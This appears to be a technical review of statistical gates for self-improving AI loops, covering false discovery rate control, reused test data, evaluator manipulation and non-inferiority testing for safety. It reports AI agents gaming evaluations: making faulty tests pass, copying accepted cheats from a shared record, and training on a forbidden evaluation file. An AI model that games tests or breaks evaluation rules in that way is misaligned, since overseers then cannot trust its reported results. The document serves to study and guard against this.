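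An allowance that depends on past success can be too large when conditions change. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. LORD++ made a burst of false discoveries after the change because its earlier discoveries had left it with a large allowance. The paper calls this "piggybacking". Automated searches often follow the same pattern, with easy gains early and few later. If a search accepts 95 real improvements and then five false ones in a row, the overall share of false acceptances is still only 5%. The paper's remedy gives discoveries less weight as they age, which smoothed out most of the burst but also reduced power in the second half.

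### Which rules suit a self-improving loop

The tests in a self-improving loop are not independent, because each result affects the next incumbent and the next proposal. LORD++ guarantees its false discovery rate when p-values are independent or positively dependent, meaning roughly that they tend to be low together. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends this guarantee to tests whose positive dependence is limited to nearby tests. A loop can easily break these conditions by creating negative dependence. If a candidate passes by luck on a particular set of tasks and becomes the incumbent, the next candidate will tend to look worse on the same tasks.

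e-LOND avoids the problem because its proof never uses the relationship between tests. A candidate passes only if αₖ times its e-value is at least 1. If R candidates passed before it, the run will end with at least R + 1 acceptances, so one false acceptance adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. Its expected contribution is therefore at most the expected value of αₖ × e-value / (R + 1). The factor R + 1 cancels, leaving q × γₖ times the e-value, and a useless candidate's e-value averages at most 1. Adding up all the tests gives at most q.

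The drawback of e-LOND is that it fixes its weights in advance. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes e-LORD, which can adjust how much of the remaining error budget it uses on each test. A test at level αₖ uses αₖ/(R + 1) of the budget, where R is the number of earlier acceptances. The same amount of budget therefore allows a higher level after more acceptances, but acceptances never add to the budget. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under complex dependence, it is hard to measure how much damage one false acceptance may do later.

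| Rule | Controls | Assumption about the tests | Effect of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ/[k(k + 1)] | Familywise error rate | Each test is valid given everything before it | None |
| LORD++ | False discovery rate | p-values are independent or positively dependent | Adds new allowance |
| e-LOND | False discovery rate | Each e-value is valid, with any dependence between them | Raises later levels |
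| e-LORD | False discovery rate | Each e-value is valid given earlier decisions | Makes later tests cheaper |

If every candidate is tested on freshly drawn tasks, the familywise schedule, e-LOND and e-LORD all suit the loop. Another option is SupLORD, from *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020). It works with p-values that are valid given earlier decisions, and it lets the operator end the run at any time.

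None of these rules can correct an individual test that is invalid. If the proposer has learned which tasks the gate uses, a useless candidate's e-value may average more than 1, and the proof for e-LOND then fails at its last step. Xu and Ramdas cite data reuse as one reason to want a method that works under any dependence, but they do not assume that anyone chooses the hypotheses in response to earlier results, as a self-improving loop does.

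### TRUST

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, adapt e-LORD to agents that edit their own harness. Their gate, TRUST, starts with a budget q and sets the level for round t at

αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (R + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. Bₜ is the remaining budget, R is the number of acceptances so far and ρₜ is the fraction of the budget to spend. By default, TRUST spreads the budget evenly over the remaining rounds. A language model then reads the proposed edit and the history of the run and recommends spending more or less on the test. Its advice can waste budget but can't break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes the level before it sees the round's results.

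The paper's budget is 30% over 30 rounds, so by default each round spends 1 percentage point. The first candidate needs an e-value of 100. The requirement falls to 50 after one acceptance and to 33 after two.

The guarantee is much weaker than the term "false discovery rate" might suggest. TRUST counts an acceptance as an error only if the candidate's true score is at least 10 points below the incumbent's. Under the theorem, such candidates make up at most 30% of acceptances on average. A gate could satisfy this bound while accepting any number of changes that each lose 9 points. The theorem also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing tasks.

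The tolerance makes candidates much easier to accept. On tasks with right-or-wrong scores, a first-round candidate would pass by winning five of 40 tasks and tying the rest. With no tolerance, it would need 11 wins. When Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero in one experiment, TRUST accepted no changes in any run. With a tolerance of 15 points, it accepted many more, but about 58% of them did not improve the test score.

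The main experiments tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on each of three benchmarks, for six settings in total. HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several articles, DROP tests reading comprehension and APPS tests programming. Each gate ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds, using up to 40 of 200 validation tasks per round. Gao and colleagues measured the results on another 300 tasks. They had planted weaknesses in the initial harness, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title in the supplied text, which left room for large improvements from the start.

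The table gives averages over the six settings. It counts an acceptance as false if the test score did not rise, which is stricter than the definition in the theorem.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Acceptances that were false | Real improvements accepted | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Familywise, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
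| Familywise, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

One of the greedy rule's mistakes on APPS was accepting an instruction to check each program against the first example in the problem. Four of the 40 validation scores rose and two fell, for an average gain of 4 points, but the score on the 300 test problems fell from 75% to 67%.

TRUST clearly made fewer false acceptances than the greedy rule, but its advantage in final score is less certain. The greedy rule finished highest in two settings, DROP with DeepSeek and APPS with Qwen. If the runs are independent, the average difference of 1.2 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. TRUST's false acceptance rate of 2.78% is also based on few errors. The reported averages and standard errors imply that only two of its 30 runs had any false acceptances, which made up half of the accepted changes in one run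 and a third in the other. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues tested the language model's budgeting advice, it raised the final score by 1.1 points, which was within the noise.

The two familywise gates together accepted only three changes in 60 runs. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that familywise control is too conservative, but the choice of test explains much of the result. Even with their very generous familywise limit of 50%, the Hoeffding test on 40 tasks requires a measured gain of 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the last, by Wu and colleagues' formula. The exact paired test that Wu and colleagues used on ImageNet-100 would be far less demanding. At the same levels, on tasks scored right or wrong, a candidate with no losses would pass with three wins in the first round and eight in the last. A fair comparison of the two kinds of error control would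 have used the same efficient test for both.

### Whether a run needs correction at all

ZayxShawn argues that PACE needs no correction for the number of candidates. PACE tests each candidate separately at the 5% level, so errors do not compound across rounds as they do under the greedy rule. ZayxShawn also tried a version that controlled the false discovery rate and found it too cautious. At a target of 1%, it missed the one real improvement in the experiment. With 20 development tasks, it gained 41 points on average, compared with about 58 for PACE.

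Gao and colleagues' results give this argument some support. PACE had a lower rate of false acceptances than TRUST, although it also accepted fewer real improvements. But a run of 30 useless candidates is an easy test, because testing each at the 5% level produces at most 1.5 false acceptances on average. With 1,000 useless candidates, that average could be as high as 50.

PACE would often make far fewer than 50 false acceptances, because small samples make its test stricter than its nominal level. If ten tasks are discordant, a useless candidate passes only by winning the first eight. The probability of that is 0.4%, or about four false acceptances in 1,000. It rises to 2.1% with 20 discordant tasks and approaches 4% with unlimited tasks. A developer who enlarges the development set to detect smaller gains, as ZayxShawn suggests, would therefore let through more useless changes too. PACE's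 low error count in short runs with 40 tasks is no reason to expect a low count in a long run with thousands.

If real improvements are rare, or every accepted change goes straight into a system in use, the operator needs a limit on errors across the whole run. A search that works in a sandbox needs this stricter limit only at release. If the developer tests the combined changes once a week before releasing them, a familywise limit of 5% over a year allows each of the 52 tests an error rate of about 0.1%. If a week's changes gain 4 points in total and 20% of tasks are discordant, each release test needs about 1,900 fresh tasks for 80% power. The familywise guarantee would apply to the releases, not to the individual changes in them.

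## Reused test data and evaluators the system can influence

The weekly release tests described above each need about 1,900 fresh tasks. Many automated loops instead test every candidate on the same few hundred tasks, because good tasks take a lot of work to write and grade. The guarantees described so far don't automatically cover this reuse, because they all need some version of the condition in Wu and colleagues' theorem that a useless candidate's chance of passing, given everything that happened earlier in the run, is at most the test's level.

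The test is therefore valid only if the candidate is fixed before testing starts and the results are fair evidence about the candidate, whatever the proposer learned beforehand. A proposer that has seen earlier scores on the same tasks can violate the second condition unintentionally.

### How a useless change passes on 200 familiar tasks

Suppose a gate uses the same 200 tasks for every test and reports each candidate's score. The proposer tries 50 small prompt edits. Each edit changes the outcome on a different four tasks and is equally likely to fix or break each one, so no edit helps on average. The best possible result for a single edit is to fix all four tasks, which happens by luck one time in 16, so none of the 50 can pass a test at the 5% level.

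However, the proposer can see that about 16 of the edits scored higher than the incumbent, and it combines them. The combination wins about 50 tasks and loses about 12, an apparent gain of 19 points. A fair coin would do that well less than once in a million attempts. The combination is no better than the incumbent on new tasks, yet this result would pass even under the shrinking familywise budget from the previous section, which sets the significance level of the 51st test at about 0.002%.

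Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*. The candidate contains information about the 200 tasks, so the same tasks can no longer test it fairly.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, cites evidence of how much these problems hurt agents' results in machine-learning competitions. When experimenters chose each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score, the share of submissions that won medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to reuse of the validation set and to agents that game the scores they report. The gap probably overstates the harm, because choosing by test score also picks submissions that were lucky on the test.

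### Fresh tasks and sealed holdouts

Testing every candidate on fresh tasks eliminates the problem. However, each decision then requires about 6,200 new tasks to detect a 1-point gain, as calculated in the first section. A program that generates tasks can reduce the work of producing them, but the guarantee then covers only the kind of task it generates.

A sealed holdout requires fewer resources. The loop searches freely on development tasks, and the developer opens the holdout once, to test the finished bundle of changes. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares four versions of an agent on several benchmarks outside the one used to select them, which also tests whether the gains carry over to other kinds of work. A holdout is no longer sealed once its result influences the search, so if a bundle fails and the proposer uses the scores to repair it, the next bundle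 needs a new holdout.

### Telling the proposer less

Machine-learning competitions faced the same problem with public leaderboards. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates it with an attack on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50% and submits their majority vote. The vote's leaderboard score rises well above 50%, by an amount proportional to √(k/n) for k guesses and n labels, but its score on 8,000 other labels stays at 50%.

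Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the best previous one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits the number of such improvements and therefore the number of possible feedback histories. The proof adds up the chance of error over all these histories. In the worst case, the error in the best reported score grows only as (log k / n)^(1/3). A version without a preset margin requires an improvement of one standard error, measured on paired results.

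The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is too loose to confirm small gains. With 10,000 tasks and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the reported best score is within about 16 points of the true best score, with 95% confidence. If all the submissions were fixed in advance, the error bound would be 2.3 points. Reducing the Ladder's bound to 1 point would take nearly 50 million tasks.

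In practice, the Ladder does much better than its bound guarantees. Under the attack, its bias was no larger than chance would produce among that many random guesses. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who check only whether their latest submission clearly beats their best one are already using something like the Ladder.

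A gate can reveal even less by answering only "accepted" or "rejected". In the example above, 50 plain rejections would have given the proposer no information about which edits to combine. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this approach under the name SparseValidate. If the answers so far fit into b bits, the proposer has seen one of at most 2^b possible histories, and a test strict enough to cover all of them stays valid on reused data.

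If a run has 1,000 candidates and the gate closes after 20 acceptances, there are about 10^43 possible combinations of earlier history and next test. Dividing a 5% familywise error rate among all of them gives each test a tiny significance threshold, but the number of tasks a test needs grows only logarithmically as that threshold shrinks. The table compares this approach with using fresh tasks, for detecting a 1-point gain with 80% power at 10% discordance.

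| Method | Tasks per test | Different tasks needed for 1,000 tests | Paired evaluations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks every time | 22,400 | 22.4 million | 22.4 million |
| One reused set, accept-or-reject answers only | 222,000 | 222,000 | 222 million |

Reuse requires a hundredth as many tasks but ten times as much computation. It suits a developer whose tasks take a lot of work to write but little computation to run. The calculation assumes that the proposer learns about the tasks only through the gate's outputs, so a log file that shows the proposer which tasks failed would invalidate it.

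*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. One agent explores using a validation set, and a second must reproduce the result from a short prompt and the training data. If a short prompt is enough, the final model cannot depend on many details of the validation set. This protection failed when the experimenters gave the agents direct access to the validation data.

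Parallel proposers can also get around a limit on feedback by pooling what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Fifty proposers that share information should therefore have a single record of the best score between them.

Thresholdout, the better-known method from Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's average score on development data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ too much, Thresholdout returns an estimate of the holdout average with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the holdout size, n, but only about n² of them may uncover overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a limitation and proposes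 an alternative. An automated proposer that optimises hard against the development tasks could reach that limit much sooner than a careful analyst. The added noise also makes gains of a point or less harder to detect.

### TRUST's correction for overlapping samples

Gao and colleagues let the proposer see validation feedback and require stronger results to compensate. TRUST returns its validation tasks to the pool after every round. If each round uses 40 of the 200 tasks, the first five rounds cover about 67% of the pool and the first ten about 89%.

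Before drawing each task, TRUST calculates the probability ζ that an earlier round used it. It then adds ζ × β to the average result that a candidate must beat, where β is a fixed allowance for the bias from reuse. TRUST rescales score differences to run from 0 to 1, so the default β of 0.01 corresponds to 2 percentage points. Once the gate has used every task, a candidate passes only with evidence that it is less than 8 points worse than the incumbent, instead of less than 10.

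The guarantee holds only if β is at least as large as the true bias, and Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate that bias. The bias depends on what the proposer sees, since a list of failed tasks reveals different information from a summary of common errors. In the 50-edit example, the bias is 19 points, so β would have to exceed 0.09. A developer could estimate the bias by retesting accepted changes on fresh tasks, but could just as well use those tasks in the gate instead.

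Gao and colleagues tried several values of β in one of their six settings. Without the correction, 23% of accepted changes did not improve the test score. The share fell to 10% at a β of 0.01 and to zero at 0.03. These results support the direction of the effect, but five runs per value are too few to determine which β is right.

### A fixed list or future use

The combination of 16 edits actually solves about 38 more of those 200 tasks than the incumbent does, so whether it counts as a false acceptance depends on what the developer wants to know.

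Wu and colleagues prove that a gate may keep drawing tasks at random from the same frozen pool, even tasks it has used before, if it fixes the candidate before each new set of draws. The guarantee then concerns average performance on the pool. More draws reduce uncertainty about that average but provide no evidence about performance outside the pool. Their ImageNet-100 experiment therefore ended with a check on unused images.

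A guarantee about a fixed list of tasks is enough if the system will face only those tasks, such as a compiler that only has to handle a company's 200 existing programs. If the tasks represent future requests, the guarantee must also cover requests that aren't on the list, because a model that refuses every prompt on a list of known attacks may still comply with a new one.

### When selection bias makes an audit safer

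Reusing test data can work against the candidate. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a developer who scores several models on a panel of 256 questions, keeps the best one, trains an update of it and asks whether the update is better. If the update is judged on the same panel, it has to beat a score that is inflated because the original model was chosen for scoring best on those questions. Reuse also saves money because only the update has to answer the questions, so 256 new evaluations produce 256 pairs instead of 128.

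Chen and Li prove that the exact paired test keeps its 5% limit on the error rate, which a bias in the safe direction on average would not be enough to guarantee. If only the update gets a question right, the original model's wrong answer made that model less likely to be selected. Selection therefore cannot make a useless update more likely to win.

The proof requires that the questions be drawn independently and scored right or wrong, and that the developer choose the model with the highest score on the panel. Most importantly, it requires the developer to fix the training recipe for the update before seeing the panel's results.

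In experiments with two small language models, the inflated score put updates at an average disadvantage of 1.1 to 1.8 points. On a benchmark of banking questions, the audit with reused answers accepted 22 of 24 helpful updates and none of 24 from recipes designed to do harm. An audit with fresh questions and the same budget accepted 21 of the helpful updates and none of the others. On a word-inflection benchmark, the fresh audit accepted 28 of 32 helpful updates, compared with 26 for the audit with reused answers. The experiments therefore do not show that reuse leads to better decisions. Reuse had a clearer advantage in letting the audit stop early, once the remaining questions could not change the verdict. On the banking benchmark, this saved 96 of 256 evaluations, compared with 48 for the fresh audit.

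The protection disappears when the developer chooses an update for its score on the same panel used to audit it. Chen and Li construct a case with a panel of 19 questions and two updates that are exactly as good as the original model. If the developer fixes one update in advance, the audit wrongly accepts it 2.8% of the time. If the developer picks whichever scored higher on the panel, the rate rises to 5.3%, above the 5% limit.

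Selection bias thus makes an audit safer when it inflates the incumbent's score and the candidate's design does not depend on the test data. The first update after a model selection can meet both conditions. A self-improving loop usually doesn't, because its proposer designs each change after seeing how earlier ones scored. The theorem also covers only a single update and does not bound the errors that accumulate over several.

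### Evaluators within the system's reach

Limiting feedback helps only if the evaluator measures what the developer intended. If a candidate can influence how it is scored, adding more tasks only reduces the statistical uncertainty around a wrong score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gives the example of a benchmark that times a GPU kernel in isolation on one fixed input. An agent can write a kernel that looks fast in that test but breaks or slows down elsewhere.

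Wu and colleagues therefore require a *protected verification layer* containing the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget. The loop may change the model, its training procedure or its task code, but no candidate may bypass or rewrite anything in this layer. Ordinary database transactions and file hashes can enforce much of this. The theorem assumes, but does not show, that the layer works as declared.

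Written rules protect test data less reliably than access control does. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports that some agents trained their models on the labelled evaluation file although the rules forbade it. Those runs scored between 0.786 and 0.829 on a hidden holdout, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. The forbidden file contained data from the same year as the holdout, so the models were better at the hidden task. Selecting models by their score on a sealed holdout would therefore have favoured the runs that broke the rules. To prevent or detect the violation, the developer would have had to restrict or monitor access to the file.

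Sengupta (2026) describes a more general problem in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the tasks and the evaluator come from outside the system. A self-evolving agent may produce its own training data, tests and tools, and each accepted change alters what it produces next. The guarantee then no longer applies. The error rate could still be low, rise slightly or get out of control, and the developer can't use the theorem to determine which.

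Sengupta's system, SEA, keeps the underlying model frozen and lets the agent modify only its harness and a small component that chooses between strategy instructions. The proposed gate for harness edits computes a lower confidence bound on the gain and then subtracts

ε × (distance between the candidate's and the incumbent's reward distributions),

where ε represents how strongly an edit changes the conditions under which the agent is judged. Like TRUST's β, ε has to be assumed. The correction also penalises real progress, because the distance is never smaller than the difference in average reward. With an ε of 0.5, a measured gain of 10 points loses at least 5. Sengupta leaves open whether the gate limits errors when the agent writes its own proposals.

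SEA's separation of two kinds of test is easier to adopt. The agent writes its own tests from the description of a software bug, and the system admits a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. These tests guide the search, while a separate grader measures the final result and never steers the agent. On 52 programming problems, all of SEA's mechanisms together raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run. Even if the first model gained four problems and lost none, all four changes would be gains by chance one time in 16. The experiments also left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long to run, so they don't measure how well it works.

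### Cheating that spreads through the record of accepted work

A proposer usually reads the history of earlier attempts, so the effects of a flaw in the evaluator can spread from one attempt to later ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One visible test in each problem had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

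Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Announcing the acceptance rule increased cheating even when agents had no example to copy. Of the single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

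Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Later agents may still cheat because even a rejected cheat gives them working code that passes the faulty test.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments started from a planted cheat, so they do not show how often a first cheat appears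 in real research loops.

Such errors are dangerous for a gate because they are not independent. A useless candidate that passes one set of fresh tasks by luck will probably fail the next, but a trick that fools the evaluator works every time. Once the gate has accepted the trick, later proposers learn it from the shared record. No significance level limits the number of false acceptances that follow. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested that.

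### Replacing the judge or the benchmark

Developers have to replace an evaluator when they find a flaw in it, when a benchmark becomes too easy or when the provider withdraws the model that grades the answers. Wu and colleagues require a new argument that the test is valid after such a replacement, and say that approval under the old rule does not carry over. A loop that uses its incumbent as the judge changes the evaluator with every acceptance, so a fixed judge is much easier to defend.

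A new evaluator should rescore both the incumbent and the candidate. If it gives every answer 3 points more than the old evaluator did, comparing the candidate's new score with the incumbent's stored score would show a 3-point gain even for a candidate that is no better. The developer should also choose the new evaluator without knowing which candidates it favours.

If the judge changes during a test, the test must restart at a wealth of 1 and count as a new test. Suppose a candidate's wealth is 15 at that point. If it carried over, the candidate could pass with a further increase of one third, but the combined evidence would show only that the candidate is better according to at least one of the two judges, which could be the old one. Restarting makes the test show that the candidate is better according to the new judge if it passes.

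The error budget has to carry over when the judge is replaced, because a developer who allows 5% for each of six judges allows up to 30% over the whole run. Under the δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule with a δ of 5%, if the old judge's last test was number 200, the new judge's first test is number 201 and has a level of about 1 in 800,000. A developer who expects replacements can reserve part of the budget for them before the run starts.

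Rules that control the false discovery rate make later tests easier to pass after each acceptance, so a developer who replaces a benchmark or judge must decide whether earlier acceptances still count. Acceptances under a sound but outdated benchmark can still count, as long as the developer judges each by the measure in force at the time. If the developer replaced the old judge because candidates were fooling it, some of those acceptances were probably false, and the developer should also remove the error allowance gained from them.

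## Showing that safety has not got worse, once and over many changes

Most of the gates described so far test whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. To meet a safety requirement, the developer usually has to show instead that the change has not made the system worse. No finite set of tests can show that a safety score is exactly unchanged, so the developer has to choose the largest loss to tolerate, called the *non-inferiority margin*, and then show that the true loss is smaller. Drug companies run *non-inferiority trials* when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an established one and only has to work about as well. Stockfish's simplification tests do the same for patches that make the code simpler.

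The null hypothesis in such a test is that the candidate is worse by at least the margin.

### Three rules that are easy to confuse

A developer who promises to check that safety did not get worse could mean any of three rules, which Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set side by side. Let D be the measured change in the safety score, s its standard error and ε the margin. At the 5% level the rules are:

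| Rule | Accept the candidate if | What acceptance means |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D ≥ −ε | The measured loss was within the margin |
| No detected harm | D + 1.645s ≥ −ε | The data did not prove a loss beyond the margin |
| Non-inferiority | D − 1.645s ≥ −ε | The data ruled out a loss beyond the margin |

In their example, a candidate's true loss is 0.20, the margin is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule accepts any measured loss up to about 0.21, so this candidate has a 56% chance of passing. The non-inferiority rule requires a measured gain of at least 0.11, so the chance falls to 0.08%. Under the point-estimate rule, it is about 7%.

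The amount of data also affects the rules differently. The next table repeats the calculation with a ninth as many tasks, which triples the standard error, and with four times as many, which halves it. The last column shows how often the non-inferiority rule accepts a candidate that changes nothing.

| Standard error | Loses 0.20: point estimate | Loses 0.20: no detected harm | Loses 0.20: non-inferiority | No change: non-inferiority |
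|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 31% | 87% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.001% | 26% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, less testing makes a harmful change easier to pass, and a developer who ran no safety tests could accept every change. A proposer rewarded for accepted changes would do best with the smallest and noisiest safety evaluation available. The non-inferiority rule reverses this incentive because a small sample makes a change harder to accept, so whoever wants it accepted has to supply more evidence. However, the rule also rejects most harmless changes when data are scarce.

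A report that a change had "no significant effect on safety" usually means that the change passed the no-detected-harm rule. Dividing the safety evaluation into many categories can make that rule even weaker. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a candidate whose loss in one category was slightly beyond the margin, with 512 examples per category. The no-detected-harm rule accepted it in 92.7% of trials with one category and 99.7% with 32. With 32 categories, each harm test used a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms, which made the real harm harder to detect. An exact non-inferiority test accepted the candidate in 2.6% of the trials with 32 categories.

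### Choosing the margin

In a drug trial, researchers usually choose a margin that preserves a set share of the established drug's advantage over a placebo, often half. Half would be far too low for most AI safeguards. If a model without safeguards complies with 90% of dangerous requests and the safeguarded version with 2%, preserving half of the benefit would allow compliance to rise to 46%.

A better way to choose the margin is to start from the harm it would allow. If a model receives 100,000 dangerous requests a month, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows up to 500 more harmful answers a month, and the developer can judge whether that is acceptable. The starting rate matters too, because an extra half-point is a 2.5% increase in failures for a model that already fails on 20% of requests but a 50% increase for one that fails on 1%.

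The margin also determines how many tasks the test needs. For a candidate that does not change safety on average, the sample-size formula from the first section applies with the margin in place of the gain. If candidate and incumbent differ in safety on 2% of tasks, a margin of 0.5 points requires about 4,900 paired tasks for 80% power, and a margin of 0.05 points requires about 490,000. The number of tasks also depends on the candidate's true effect, because the test has to distinguish that effect from the margin. A candidate that loses 0.25 points needs about 20,000 tasks to pass a 0.5-point margin with the same power, while one that gains 0.5 points needs about 1,200.

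The developer must fix the margin before seeing the test results, because a margin chosen afterwards could be made wide enough to pass almost any candidate. Zhang, Wu and Qian let the developer use development data to choose the margin but require independent data for the test. If the candidate fails the test, their procedure keeps the incumbent.

Their experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits allowed a loss of 3 points on each digit, but had only 35 to 37 test images per digit, which was too few for that margin. In five runs, the gate rejected every candidate. They then continued training on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the gate again rejected every candidate it tested. With 36 images, their test, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires a measured gain of about 38 points on every digit at the 5% level. Even a perfect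 candidate would have failed, because the incumbent was already right about 95% of the time.

### How tolerated losses add up

Suppose a gate uses a margin of 0.5 points and accepts 200 changes that each truly lose 0.05 points. Each loss is a tenth of the margin, so every acceptance is correct, but together the changes lose 10 points. A model that began by refusing 95% of dangerous requests would then refuse 85%, which triples its failure rate from 5% to 15%.

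The gate is unlikely to stop this. If a harmless change passes 80% of the time, one that loses 0.05 points passes 72%. A stricter error budget doesn't help either, because it limits false acceptances and there are none here.

The losses add up this way only if the changes tend to reduce safety. If each change were equally likely to gain or lose 0.05 points, the total after 200 changes would typically be within about 0.7 points of zero. But a search for capability can easily favor changes that reduce safety, since making a model less cautious may raise its capability score.

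Medical statisticians call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, so that a series of slightly worse drugs ends with one that is much worse than the first.

### Bio-creep in medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update medical software by following a protocol approved in advance, instead of seeking a new review for every change. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what such a protocol would need in order to prevent bio-creep. They assumed that the manufacturer could propose any change, including a harmful one, and could react to earlier results.

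Feng and colleagues judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both and better on at least one. The simplest policies test each candidate at the 5% level against a single earlier version, either the latest approved one or the original. Feng and colleagues also designed two policies that test each candidate against every version approved so far, and each policy limits a different error rate.

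The *bad approval count* is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, so gradual decline counts as an error. The policy that controls this count divides an error allowance among the tests in the window, and each share becomes available again when its test leaves the window. Without a window, the allowance would run out, as in the alpha-death described earlier.

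The other error rate divides the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the expected number of new *benchmarks*. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The manufacturer is therefore allowed more bad approvals if it proves more improvements. If the rate were divided by the number of approvals instead, a manufacturer could raise its allowance by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions and collecting approvals. The policy also limits the corresponding ratio for false benchmarks.

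Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In the first, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal could pass as acceptable on its own, but every two in a row made both measures worse overall. In the second, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. In the third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table shows sensitivity, and the results for specificity were almost identical.

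| Candidate compared with | Gradual decline: final | Ups and downs: final | Large improvements: average during run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original kept) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions, bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| All approved versions, benchmark ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

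The policy that compared each candidate only with the latest version did badly in the gradual decline, where it approved about nine changes and lost 7 points. Comparing candidates with the original prevented that, but did poorly when versions improved and then got worse. Once the software was much better than the original, the original was too easy a standard, and the policy approved about 42 changes, many of them harmful. Only the policies that compared each candidate with every approved version did well in both simulations.

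These policies approved real improvements more slowly. When every proposal was a large gain, average sensitivity over the run was about 1.5 points lower than when proposals were compared with the latest version. The paper's text gives the gap between the final models as 4%, but its results table shows almost none, so the main drawback was delay.

The protection has limits. Feng and colleagues set the error allowance at 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 time steps, which permits two or three over 200 steps. The protection also depends on the ranking of versions staying the same over time. When the researchers made the ranking fluctuate, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the original version. Safety rankings could fluctuate similarly if attackers change their methods and a version that resisted the old attacks better does worse against the new ones.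 Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

### What each remedy costs

Zhang, Wu and Qian recommend either comparing every release with a fixed reference (an earlier version that the developer keeps unchanged) or setting a cumulative limit on tolerated losses. They did not test these remedies, but the sample-size formula gives a rough idea of the sample size needed for each, and for a comparison with all earlier versions.

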